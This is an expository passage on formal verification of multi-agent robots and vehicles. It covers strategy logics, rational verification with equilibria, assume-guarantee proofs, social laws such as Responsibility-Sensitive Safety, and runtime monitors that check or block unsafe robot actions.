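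For example, two robots might start with their clocks half a cycle apart. When the first robot flashes, the second robot's clock jumps from 0.5 to 0.65. The second robot therefore flashes early, after another 0.35 of a cycle, and the first robot's clock jumps from 0.35 to 0.455. The jumps gradually bring the clocks together, and the robots synchronise at the ninth flash, although neither program refers to synchronisation.

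Schupp and colleagues' first models could handle at most seven robots. After they adapted the software to the structure of the problem, it proved in just under four minutes that 280 robots synchronise. That proof required each clock to start at an exactly known value. When they let each starting value vary within a hundredth of a cycle, the software verified two robots but failed to verify three in the minute allotted. With uncertain clocks, the software sometimes cannot determine which robot flashes first. It then has to follow every possible order, and the possibilities multiply with each flash. Nobody can set a physical clock exactly, so the method's present limit is closer to two or three robots than to 280.

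The same example shows why a partly failed robot can harm a swarm more than one that fails completely. If a robot stops flashing, the others synchronise without it. But suppose its light still works and a clock fault makes it flash ten times per cycle. After a reset, a healthy robot's clock reaches 0.13 at the first of these flashes, then about 0.30, 0.52 and 0.80 at the next three, and the fifth resets it. Every healthy robot that can see the faulty one therefore flashes twice as often as it should.

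A parameterised proof for identical robots covers neither fault, because a broken robot no longer matches the template. An engineer has to anticipate each kind of fault and model it as another kind of agent.

### What a coalition can guarantee

In all these models, the verifier knows every agent's program. But a hospital corridor also contains nurses, visitors and perhaps robots from another company, all with their own aims. Logics of strategy describe what such agents can bring about.

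The best known is *alternating-time temporal logic*, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman published in 2002. Its central formula, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ, is true if the agents in the coalition C have strategies that together make φ true whatever the other agents do. For example, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ □ ¬contact means that the robot can avoid contact forever, even if every other agent tries to cause it.

A small game shows how this differs from ordinary model checking. Robots A and B have to get into a ward through either its north door or its south door. They choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. Both get in if they choose different doors, but if they choose the same door, they jam and neither gets in. Patients are asleep beside the north door, and A is noisy, so the hospital would like A to use the south door.

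"No jam" fails under ordinary model checking because some runs contain a jam. A cannot guarantee it alone, since B may pick the same door, but A and B together can guarantee it by agreeing on different doors. By choosing the south door, A can guarantee on its own that it stays away from the north door. But this shows only what A is able to do. A's goal of getting in gives it no reason to prefer one door to the other.

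A guarantee that must hold whatever all the other agents do is very strong and sometimes useless. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has to keep its passenger safe. If all the drivers in the world might conspire to kill the passenger, the best strategy is to leave the car locked in a garage. A verifier who wants the car to drive has to assume something about the other drivers, such as that they pursue their own goals sensibly.

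### Checking only the equilibria

*Rational verification* builds on this assumption. In *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) give each agent a goal, written as a temporal formula, and consider only runs in which the agents' strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent that misses its goal could have reached it by changing only its own strategy. The verifier can then check whether a property φ holds in some equilibrium or in all of them.

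The game with two doors has four possible outcomes. If both robots choose the same door, either of them could have got in by choosing the other one, so these outcomes are not equilibria. The two outcomes with different doors are equilibria, because both robots reach their goals. The answers for the two properties now come apart:

| Question | No jam | A avoids the north door |
|---|---|---|
| Does it hold in every run? | no | no |
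| Can A guarantee it alone? | no | yes |
| Can A and B guarantee it together? | yes | yes |
| Does it hold in some Nash equilibrium? | yes | yes |
| Does it hold in every Nash equilibrium? | yes | no |

Knowing that some equilibrium has the desired property is most useful to a designer who can choose all the strategies. Gutierrez and colleagues describe two warehouse robots on a four-by-four grid with obstacles, where each has to reach the opposite corner and neither can stand still. With one arrangement of the obstacles, no equilibrium lets both arrive without a crash, because only one robot has a safe place to shuttle back and forth while the other passes. A safe equilibrium exists with another arrangement, which gives both robots such a place. Their tool, EVE, can find the strategies as well as report that they exist. Each robot's owner can then install its strategy, knowing that no other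 owner could achieve an unmet goal by reprogramming only their own robot.

A "yes" for every equilibrium is empty if no equilibrium exists. Suppose B is now an inspection robot that has to use the same door as A, while A still has to be alone to get in. Whichever doors they choose, one of them would have done better with the other door, so there is no equilibrium in which each robot simply picks a door. Every property then holds in all such equilibria, including "there is a jam" and "there is no jam", so the verifier first has to check that at least one equilibrium exists. PRISM-games, the tool that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, also allows strategies that choose at random, and a one-shot game like this one then always has an equilibrium.

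Some equilibria also depend on threats that no sensible agent would carry out. Suppose the agents have their original goals, but B acts first while A watches. A's strategy is to enter by a free door if B stays outside, and to follow B into the same door if B moves. B's strategy is to stay outside forever. This is a Nash equilibrium, because A gets in and B would only cause a jam by moving. But if B did move, A would lose its own delivery by following. *Subgame-perfect* equilibria exclude such cases by requiring each strategy to be sensible after every possible course of events, including those the strategies would avoid. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game, B gets in.

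*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) describes another version of the question. The verifier specifies the strategies that one agent, the leader, may follow, and then checks whether the leader's objective holds when all the other agents respond rationally. Of these formulations, this one is closest to the position of a robot's manufacturer, who controls only one program and can at best guess at the other agents' goals.

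### The price of reasoning about rationality

Rational verification takes much more computation than ordinary model checking. In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) point out that checking a formula of linear temporal logic, the kind with □ and ◇, needs memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Rational verification with goals in the same logic takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size n. For n = 5 this is about four billion, and for n = 6 it is about 18 billion billion. The running time of EVE's procedure grows doubly exponentially with the length of the agents' goals, exponentially with the number of agents, and only polynomially with the number of states.

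Rational verification is easier when the agents' goals are simpler. Many practical goals have the form "if some things keep happening, then others keep happening". For example, □◇ free → □◇ delivered means that if the doorway keeps becoming free, the robot keeps delivering. If all the agents' goals have this form, rational verification is in the same complexity class as ordinary model checking. If the property to be verified also has this form, the time grows only polynomially for a fixed number of agents.

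The 2020 tests of EVE show roughly what is feasible. For a protocol in which computers pass updates to one another, checks with six agents took 6 to 11 minutes, and checks with seven did not finish within two hours. For a simpler voting protocol, checks with eight agents took 8 to 12 minutes. Checking two robots on a seven-by-seven grid took about 49 seconds on average. The other tools in the comparison could generally handle only smaller cases.

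These results assume that every agent can see the full state of the game. Without this assumption, the problem is undecidable with more than two agents. The assumption is a serious restriction for embodied agents, which all rely on sensors that miss things. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) notes another limit, which is that researchers in the field strongly prefer deterministic systems and agents. It studies games that involve chance and end after a fixed number of steps.

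### Peers that are not in equilibrium

The main objection to rational verification is that real peers need not be in equilibrium, even when they are all rational. In the game with two doors, "no jam" holds in every Nash equilibrium. Suppose that A's manufacturer expects B to go north and B's manufacturer expects A to go north. Each robot goes south, which is the best response to what its manufacturer expects, and they jam. Each robot is following its part of an equilibrium, but the two equilibria are different. The theorem covers only equilibria, so it does not rule out this jam. This kind of failure seems likely in traffic between machines from different companies.

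The verifier also has to know what the other agents want. Kwiatkowska and colleagues analyse three cars at a junction, each of which can proceed or yield. A car scores 5 for getting through, −5 for yielding to another, and −100 or −1,000 for a crash, depending on who had right of way. In the equilibrium with the highest total score, cars 1 and 3 proceed and car 2 yields. The researchers then change only car 2's score for the case where all three proceed, from −1,000 to −4.5, to represent a reckless driver who would slightly rather crash than wait.

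With this change, car 2 prefers to proceed even when the others do, so the old equilibrium disappears. In the new best equilibrium, cars 1 and 3 yield and car 2 goes first. If the builder of car 1 had proved it safe on the assumption that car 2 prefers to avoid a crash, car 1 would drive into the junction and collide. Inspecting car 1 could not have revealed the error, because it would be in a number that encodes car 2's preferences.

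People make this problem worse because their goals can rarely be written as formulas. An equilibrium also guarantees only that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so two drivers who change theirs together may still gain. Treating a person as free to do anything avoids all these assumptions, but it may leave the car no way to drive that counts as safe.

Rational verification is unnecessary where one organisation runs all the robots, as in many warehouses and hospitals. The organisation knows every program and can check the joint model directly, as far as state explosion allows. Rational verification is most useful where several owners know each other's goals reasonably well but do not control each other's machines. Even there, something has to determine which equilibrium the agents follow, and a signal that they can all see is one way to do this. In the original version of the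 junction, the fairest equilibrium without a signal has all three cars yielding most of the time, and each scores between −9 and −10 on average. With a traffic light that gives priority to car 2 half the time and to cars 1 and 3 the other half, each car's average score rises to 0, and none of them gains by ignoring the light.

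## Verifying each agent separately under shared rules

A traffic light works because each driver can count on the others to stop at red. Many engineers want to verify groups of robots on the same basis, using *assume-guarantee reasoning*. They prove that each robot follows its rules as long as the others follow theirs, then combine these proofs without building a model of the whole group.

Verifying each agent separately avoids state explosion. Checking five robots with ten local states each means searching ten states five times, plus whatever is needed to describe what each robot assumes about the others. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) recommend the method for this reason, but warn that it can give false results when the assumptions and guarantees depend on each other.

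Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, uses a compact notation for such a bargain:

⟨P⟩ X ⟨Q⟩

This means that if agent X is part of a system in which the assumption P holds, then the guarantee Q holds there too. Someone still has to show that P is true, usually by proving that another agent satisfies it.

### A finder and a lifter

Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to two robots that look for survivors after an earthquake. One searches the ruins and the other lifts rubble. For the searcher, they used belief-based model checking to prove this formula:

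□ (B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The search robot never believes that it can leave an area without also believing that it has found somebody or that the area is empty. Those beliefs may be wrong, because its sensors can miss a person under the rubble. If an engineer also assumes that the sensors detect every survivor and the motors work, the conclusion applies to the world as well as the robot's beliefs, so either the robot finds the survivor or the area really is empty.

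The lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors indicate that the person is clear of it. Nobody can prove that this moment will come, since a beam may be too heavy to move. Fisher and colleagues therefore wrote the lifter's success into the formula as an assumption and verified the whole implication (the subscript l marks the lifter's beliefs and intentions):

□ (Iₗ free(human) ⇒ ◇ Bₗ clear) ⇒ (Bₗ receive(searcher, found) ⇒ ◇ Bₗ free(human))

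The bracket before the main arrow is the assumption that whenever the lifter intends to free the person, it eventually believes the rubble is clear. Under that assumption, a message from the searcher about a trapped person eventually leads the lifter to believe the person is free.

What the rescuers want is a result about the team: if the searcher finds somebody, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. That takes a chain of steps, and the two programs account for only some of them:

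| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The searcher finds somebody and sends a message | proof about the searcher |
| The message arrives | assumption about the radio |
| The lifter intends to free the person | proof about the lifter |
| The lifter comes to believe that the rubble is clear | assumption about its strength and sensors |
| The lifter believes that the person is free | proof about the lifter |

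If the radio fails, both robots still meet their guarantees, but the person remains under the rubble. Checking either program, however thoroughly, would not reveal this problem, because the radio is part of neither. But the method does require the engineer to write down the assumption that the radio works before combining the separate results.

### Two polite robots at a doorway

In the rescue team, the lifter depends on the searcher but the searcher does not depend on the lifter. Trouble starts when the dependence runs both ways. Take the two hospital robots that always let each other go first. Each of them, checked alone, satisfies a reasonable guarantee, which is that if the other robot eventually crosses, it eventually crosses too:

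⟨◇ crossed₂⟩ robot 1 ⟨◇ crossed₁⟩

⟨◇ crossed₁⟩ robot 2 ⟨◇ crossed₂⟩

Both robots can wait forever without crossing, even though each guarantees exactly what the other assumes. In that case neither assumption is true, so neither robot has broken its guarantee. Rushby describes the same failure with two small programs, each of which waits for the other to set a variable to 1 before setting its own.

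However, circular reasoning can be valid. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows this with two processes that share the variables c and d, both initially 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d.

| Each process guarantees | Assuming | Conclusion about the pair |
|---|---|---|
| its own variable is always 0 | the other variable is always 0 | true |
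| its own variable eventually equals 1 | the other variable eventually equals 1 | false, both stay at 0 |

The guarantee about 0 is a safety property, so any violation happens at a definite moment. If either process ever broke its guarantee, there would be a first violation, and the other process would have kept its guarantee until then. But each process breaks its guarantee only after the other has broken its own, so there can be no first violation. This argument does not apply to the guarantee about 1, because failing to do something "eventually" does not happen at any particular moment. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

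Rushby makes the sound version precise, following a rule by the computer scientist Ken McMillan. Each agent must guarantee that it meets its own requirement at step t + 1 if the other has met its requirement at every step up to t, and both must meet their requirements at the start. Suppose two robots approach each other in a corridor, and each stays in its own half at the next step as long as the other has stayed in its half so far. They start in their own halves, so they are still there at step 1, therefore also at step 2, and likewise at every later step. Rushby checked the general proof with PVS, a program for verifying mathematical arguments.

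The rule cannot prove everything that is true. Maier (2003) showed in *Compositional circular assume-guarantee rules cannot be sound and complete* that all such rules have this limit if they never prove anything false. Failing to prove that a group is safe with the rule therefore does not show that the group is unsafe.

The doorway needs a different remedy, and a priority rule is enough. Let robot 1 always go first. It now crosses as soon as no person is in the way, without waiting for robot 2 to cross. The proofs form a chain instead of a circle:

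⟨true⟩ robot 1 ⟨◇ crossed₁⟩

⟨◇ crossed₁⟩ robot 2 ⟨◇ crossed₂⟩

The word "true" marks an empty assumption, but two unstated assumptions still apply. The first is that the doorway repeatedly becomes free of people, as in the model with one robot. The second is that robot 2 stays out of the doorway in the meantime, which robot 1 relies on. This second assumption is a safety property, so the step-by-step rule can handle it.

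Under fixed priority, robot 2 may never get its turn if robot 1 keeps coming back. The hospital could instead have the robots alternate whenever both are waiting. A crossing may then depend on an earlier crossing by the other robot, but this is harmless because the chain of dependence always ends at a robot that did not have to wait. *The circular compositional proof*, a page on the verification of computer processors, uses the same kind of argument to prove liveness. To prove that one unit delivers at time t, the verifier assumes only that the other has delivered up to time t − 1. This argument does not work for the polite robots because they have no earlier crossing to start from.

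### Laws for robots

Neither robot's task implies that robot 1 should go first, so somebody has to impose that rule on both. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed a general theory of such rules in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995). A *social law* forbids certain actions in certain states. It is useful if it leaves every agent a lawful way to reach its goals, whatever the other agents do within the law.

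A law forbidding robots to move would prevent every collision in the hospital, but the robots couldn't deliver medicine. A law that robots keep to the left in corridors prevents head-on collisions and still lets them reach every ward. It can be hard to find a law that is strict enough to prevent collisions but still lets the robots do their work. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

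A social law divides the work of verification. Engineers prove once that a group whose members all obey the law has the desired property. After that, each manufacturer has to prove only that its own robot obeys. Adding a sixth robot to the hospital requires one new proof, and the other five robots don't need to be verified again. Rational verification requires engineers to guess the other robots' goals. A social law lets them assume instead that the other robots obey it, which is an improvement only if they do.

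### A lorry joins a platoon

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied this division of labour to road vehicles. A platoon is a convoy in which a professional driver steers the leading vehicle and the others follow automatically, about five metres apart. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle has to follow a fixed procedure:

1. It sends a request to the leader, which orders a vehicle in the platoon to open a gap of about 17 metres.
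2. When the gap is open, the leader sends its agreement, and the newcomer's driver changes lane by hand.
3. The newcomer's automatic speed control takes over, followed by automatic steering once it is less than 20 metres from the vehicle ahead.
4. The newcomer reports that it has joined, and the leader has the gap closed.

No single tool could verify all of this. AJPF, the checker for belief-desire-intention agents, cannot handle time, and a whole platoon is far too large for it. Uppaal, a model checker for state machines with clocks, handles time but not the agent's code. Kamali and colleagues used both:

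| | The agent | The timing |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the check | a follower's own program | a hand-built model of a leader and three followers |
| Checker | AJPF | Uppaal |
| Example of a result | it never starts to change lane unless it believes that the leader has agreed | once a vehicle has the leader's agreement, the gap is already open |
| Computing time | about 12 hours | under 3 seconds |

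A newcomer changes lane only if it believes the leader has sent its agreement, and the leader sends it only after the gap has opened. Together, these two results from the table imply that the newcomer never moves into a closed gap, provided that it never believes in an agreement the leader did not send.

Kamali and colleagues also proved a theorem that justifies combining the two kinds of result. It applies only if every specification can be split into a part about beliefs and a part about time. "The vehicle believes that it has started, and it finishes within five seconds" can be split, but "within five seconds the vehicle believes that it has started" cannot. When checking the agent, the researchers also loosened the model of its surroundings, so that a message that had to arrive within three seconds only had to arrive eventually. Any property that holds in the looser model also holds in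 the stricter one.

In the Uppaal model, joining took 50 to 90 seconds in total and leaving took 30 to 50. The paper's listed durations for the individual joining actions add up to only 30 to 70 seconds, so the model presumably includes other delays. The model also assumes that vehicles always adjust their spacing in time and that the leader handles one request at a time. Neither check covers the speed and steering controllers.

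A more serious omission is that the verified program has no plan for late radio messages, even though the vehicles depend on timely messages to cooperate. A platoon should have one procedure for staying safe when messages are briefly late and another for breaking up when the delay persists. When the researchers added these two procedures to the agent, AJPF could no longer verify anything, so they left both out.

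### How much room to leave

One organisation can install the same program in every vehicle of a platoon, but on an ordinary road, cars from many manufacturers mix with human drivers. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed rules for this setting called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. They considered road tests alone insufficient because showing that a car causes no more than one death in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Any change to the planning software would require starting the test again.

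Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never *causes* a crash. They do not try to prove that it will never crash, because a car with others on all sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay parked. They base this on the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others. They reduce that duty to five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where you cannot see well, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

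*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the proposal as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The boundary between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a society accepts, so this is a social law in the ordinary sense as well as the technical one.

The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a formula for the shortest safe gap between two cars in a lane:

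d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c)

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is its maximum acceleration until then. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most c.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives figures for two cars that are both travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour). During its half-second response time, the rear car accelerates at a = 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It covers 12.9 metres and reaches 26.5 metres per second. It then brakes at b = 0.6 g and stops after another 59.5 metres, for a total of 72.4 metres. The front car brakes at c = 1 g and stops in 31.9 metres, so the gap must be at least 40.5 metres.

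If the gap shrinks below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Two cars can collide only while the gap is unsafe, and a car that follows this rule never collides during an unsafe period. The proof moves from one unsafe period to the next, much like the proof about the robots in the corridor. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X for motion along the lane.

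Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the definitions to sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians. They show that if every road user complied, there would be no collisions, an outcome they call "utopia". Each car applies the rules to every other car separately and obeys the strictest result, so thirty neighbours require thirty short calculations instead of one very large joint model. Separate calculations work only because they chose the rules carefully. If a car also had to speed up whenever somebody approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

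This simple formula compares the places where the two cars come to rest, so it misses some collisions. Koopman and colleagues noticed that a rear car with much better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving. If the rear car brakes at 1 g and the front car at 0.3 g, with the other figures unchanged, the original formula gives a safe gap of zero, while the corrected one gives 1.4 metres. The original derivation was valid under its assumption that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. But that assumption doesn't appear in the formula, so an engineer could apply it to other cars without noticing the problem.

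The response time can also change. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) deals with cars whose driving functions run on remote computers. If sending data to and from those computers raised the response time in the example from half a second to one second, the safe gap would grow from 40.5 to 61 metres.

### When somebody breaks the rules

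The main objection to all these methods is that the guarantee no longer holds when someone who hasn't agreed to the rules breaks them. If the front car brakes harder than c, the proof no longer applies and the rear car may hit it. Human drivers have not agreed to any value of c, and their cars may have better brakes or tyres than the maker fitted. Koopman and colleagues add cases in which nobody misbehaves. A boulder may stop the front car suddenly, or a lorry may spill its load and make the road slippery. They also imagine a steep, icy valley where the front car slides to the bottom and up the far side, then slides back and hits the car that had been following at a generous distance.

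One reply is to assume the worst. The assumptions are only numbers in a formula, so the engineer can make them as pessimistic as necessary. With both cars still at 25 metres per second, this is the result:

| Assumption of the rear car | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| It can brake at 0.6 g, and the front car brakes at 1 g at most | 40.5 m |
| It can brake at 0.6 g, but the front car may stop dead | 72.4 m |
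| It may be on ice and manage only 0.05 g, and the front car brakes at 1 g at most | 695.3 m |

A car that kept a gap of nearly 700 metres on a dry summer motorway would be safe from this kind of collision but almost useless, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive cars confuse human drivers and block traffic. They want regulators to fix the values so that every driver, human or robotic, knows how much to expect of the others.

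Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the possible driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and proving a safe gap for each one. The car then switches between them, and could adopt the icy set on a bridge in near-freezing weather before it has detected any ice. This makes a gap of 40.5 metres acceptable on most days. Safety then depends on whether the car has chosen the right set, which Koopman and colleagues acknowledge is a matter of probability.

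Worst-case assumptions are harder to set for pedestrians. In one example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person standing in a residential street may start to move, accelerating at up to 2 metres per second squared, but reacts within half a second and then slows down at the same rate. The person therefore moves at most 50 centimetres, and the car has to be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. A small child who runs after a ball without noticing the car would break this assumption. But a car that allowed for a child behind every parked vehicle would hardly move, and Koopman and colleagues think this would cause permanent gridlock.

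Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also requires a car to make up for other people's mistakes. When another car fails to respond properly, a car must swerve or brake out of danger if it can do so without breaking its own obligations. This should prevent some crashes but not all, because there may be no such manoeuvre. The car also plans the manoeuvre by simply predicting that the other driver will carry on as before.

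Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a driver who did not respond properly to a dangerous situation is responsible for the crash that follows. A manufacturer can therefore hope to prove that its cars are never at fault, even though they will sometimes crash. Such a proof would be useful to courts and insurers, and would give every other manufacturer a reason to comply. It would do much less to protect pedestrians. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible for the pedestrian's injuries. The car has satisfied an ethical constraint against causing harm through carelessness, but not one that requires people to stay unharmed.

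The blame may also fall on the wrong party. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that a car may depart from the prescribed response in a way that helps other road users and still be blamed if there is a collision. It instead measures responsibility by how much one road user restricts the movements available to another.

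*CARGO* (2026), a method for training cars to cooperate, treats responsibility as a matter of degree rather than a verdict of guilty or not guilty. It compares the risk of what a car did with the risk of what a safe reference policy would have done, gives more weight to actions with more influence on other cars, and averages the excess risk over the episode. But whoever chooses the reference policy still has to decide what counts as reasonable care, which the values of b and c were meant to settle.

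### Bargains inside a single robot

The same reasoning can be applied to the parts of one machine. In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, an agenda based on discussions at an artificial intelligence conference, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) regard verifying a complete modern robot in one piece as computationally intractable. They recommend assume-guarantee reasoning across its perception, reasoning, planning and control. For example, the vision software might guarantee that it reports every person within ten metres. The planner would assume this and guarantee a route that keeps clear of everyone reported, and the controller would guarantee that the robot stays on the route.

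Nobody can state such guarantees in terms of pixels or the activity of a neural network. Zheng and colleagues therefore want the parts to exchange structured descriptions, such as a list of the objects in view and how they relate to one another, and to pass on how uncertain they are. If a planner's proof assumes that the vision software misses nobody, and the software misses one person in a thousand, the proof doesn't cover that person. The paper proposes this as a research programme and reports no robot verified in this way.

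This approach reduces the work of verifying a team again when one robot changes. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists, among the field's difficulties, teams of different robots that adapt or reconfigure themselves. If one robot gets new software, its engineers have to prove its guarantee again, but the proofs about its teammates still hold as long as the guarantee is the same. The assumptions about the world can fail even if no robot is updated. Zheng and colleagues point out that sensors degrade, surroundings change and people alter their behaviour around robots, so checks on the assumptions have to continue after the robots start work.

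## Checking conduct while the agents operate

*Runtime verification* checks a running system against its specification, so it can reveal failures that an earlier proof ruled out by assumption. A program called a *monitor* receives a stream of events from the robot, such as sensor readings and commands, and compares them with the specification, written as a formula. The monitor follows only the actual execution, so it avoids state explosion and doesn't need a complete model of the robot's surroundings.

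*Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes uncertain surroundings as a fundamental barrier to exhaustive verification in robotics. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) considers verification beforehand clearly not enough for agents that learn and for groups that agents can join or leave at any time. A learning agent may form goals and plans that nobody examined before its release.

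Monitoring can also support an earlier proof. Luckcuck and colleagues mention monitors that raise an alarm when the robot's surroundings no longer match the assumptions in the proof. But they point out that monitoring cannot guarantee in advance how a system will behave.

### From a formula to a monitor

Temporal formulas describe executions that go on forever, whereas a monitor has only the events so far, called the *trace*. It therefore returns one of three verdicts. The verdict is "violated" if every possible continuation of the trace breaks the formula, and "satisfied" if every continuation fulfils it. Otherwise it is "not yet known".

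Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, use a method called *progression*, which rewrites the formula after each event. It separates what must be true now from what remains for the future:

□p becomes (p now) ∧ □p

◇p becomes (p now) ∨ ◇p

The monitor replaces "p now" with true or false and simplifies the result. As long as p holds, □p simplifies to itself, and the verdict is "not yet known". The first time p fails, the formula becomes false and the verdict is "violated". Similarly, ◇p stays unchanged until p holds, and then becomes true.

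Another method does most of the computation before the agents start operating. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) explains how software translates the formula and its negation into two automata, then combines them into a finite-state machine with a verdict for each state. Each event then requires only one state transition. In the worst case, the machine's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, according to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), so the method is best suited to short formulas.

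Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) warn in *Monitoring ROS2* that an error in a monitor can threaten a robot's whole mission. Their tools generate the monitor's code from requirements written in a restricted form of English, so nobody has to program it by hand.

### Keeping a distance in a warehouse

*Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition* (Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues, 2020) applied a monitor to a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Contestants programmed a robot that hung from an overhead gantry in a simulated warehouse and collected parts for orders. The score depended on accuracy and speed, so a program could get full marks even if its robot hit the human operators walking around the warehouse.

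The monitor checks a rule from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. With the values that Ferrando and colleagues chose, the rule is:

d ≥ 2.5h + 1.0r + 2.6

Here d is the distance between robot and human in metres, and h and r are their speeds in metres per second. The equipment may take 1 second to react and the robot another 1.5 seconds to stop. The human may keep walking for all 2.5 seconds, and the robot continues at its present speed for the first second. The last 2.6 metres are an extra margin.

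Suppose a robot is heading towards a person at a steady 1 metre per second. The real monitor received a hundred snapshots a second, but one per second is enough to show how the verdict develops:

| Time | Human's speed | Robot's speed | Required distance | Actual distance | Verdict on "always far enough apart" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m/s | 1 m/s | 3.6 m | 8 m | not yet known |
| 1 s | 0.8 m/s | 1 m/s | 5.6 m | 7 m | not yet known |
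| 2 s | 1.2 m/s | 1 m/s | 6.6 m | 5 m | violated |
| 3 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 2.6 m | 4 m | violated |

At 3 seconds the robot and the person are far enough apart again, but the verdict stays "violated" because nothing that happens later can make "always" true. The person also contributed to the violation by walking towards the robot. Even a parked robot violates this formula as soon as somebody comes within 2.6 metres, so an engineer who wanted to judge only the robot would have to add a condition about the robot's movement.

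The monitor works with any contestant's program because it needs only the robot's observable behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues had to add a component that published the positions and speeds, which they could take directly from the simulator. In a real warehouse, the monitor would have to rely on measurements, which contain errors. They also set the robot's braking distance to zero, so the extra margin has to cover the distance the robot travels while braking. A robot that brakes evenly from 1 metre per second to a stop over 1.5 seconds travels 75 centimetres. They report that the monitor logged an error when a robot was about to hit an operator, but it did not stop the robot. They do not report how often it raised false alarms or missed violations.

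Monitors have also run on physical hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for catching space debris, with 20 requirements covering, for example, where and how hard it may grip. The monitors detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. The tests also showed that requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical equipment.

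### Properties that no trace can settle

Some properties can receive only one of the two definite verdicts, and some can receive neither:

| Property | Can the verdict be "satisfied"? | Can it be "violated"? |
|---|---|---|
| □ ¬contact | no | yes |
| ◇ delivered | yes | no |
| delivered within ten minutes | yes | yes |
| □ (person fallen → ◇ help called) | no | no |

A finite trace can never violate the rule about falls, because the robot might still call for help, and can never satisfy it, because somebody might fall later. The rule's monitor would therefore return "not yet known" even if a patient had been lying on the floor for a week. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the similar example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often.

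An *ugly prefix* is a trace after which no definite verdict can ever follow. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) calls a formula non-monitorable if it has an ugly prefix. As with the delivery, adding a deadline, such as 60 seconds for the call, solves this, but somebody has to choose the deadline.

Another option is to treat the trace so far as if it were complete. The rule about falls would then become false at each fall and true again once the robot called for help, so an alarm based on it would go off at every fall, however quickly the robot responded. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues for keeping formulas about infinite executions even in runtime verification.

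### Watching, blocking and substituting

The warehouse monitor only observes, but other monitors block a forbidden action or substitute a safe one, as *Safe-ROS* does when it replaces movement commands with a command for zero speed. Substitution is often called *shielding* in work on robots that learn by trial and error. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes shielding as overriding unsafe actions at run time.

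Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, show how blocking works on a simulated robot with wheels, an arm and a gripper. One standard software package drives the wheels and another moves the arm, and neither has complete information about what the other is doing. The monitor sits between these packages and the programs that send them requests, and enforces three rules:

- □ (drive requested → arm folded or in carrying position)
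- □ (arm movement requested → ¬driving)
- □ (gripper opening requested → ¬driving)

In one test, the robot picked up a box, started a five-metre drive, and after two metres received a request to open its gripper. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box, but when the monitor was running, it blocked the request and the robot drove on with the box in its grip. In another test, the monitor blocked arm movements during a drive. Paltrinieri and Ferrando did not test a forbidden request to drive.

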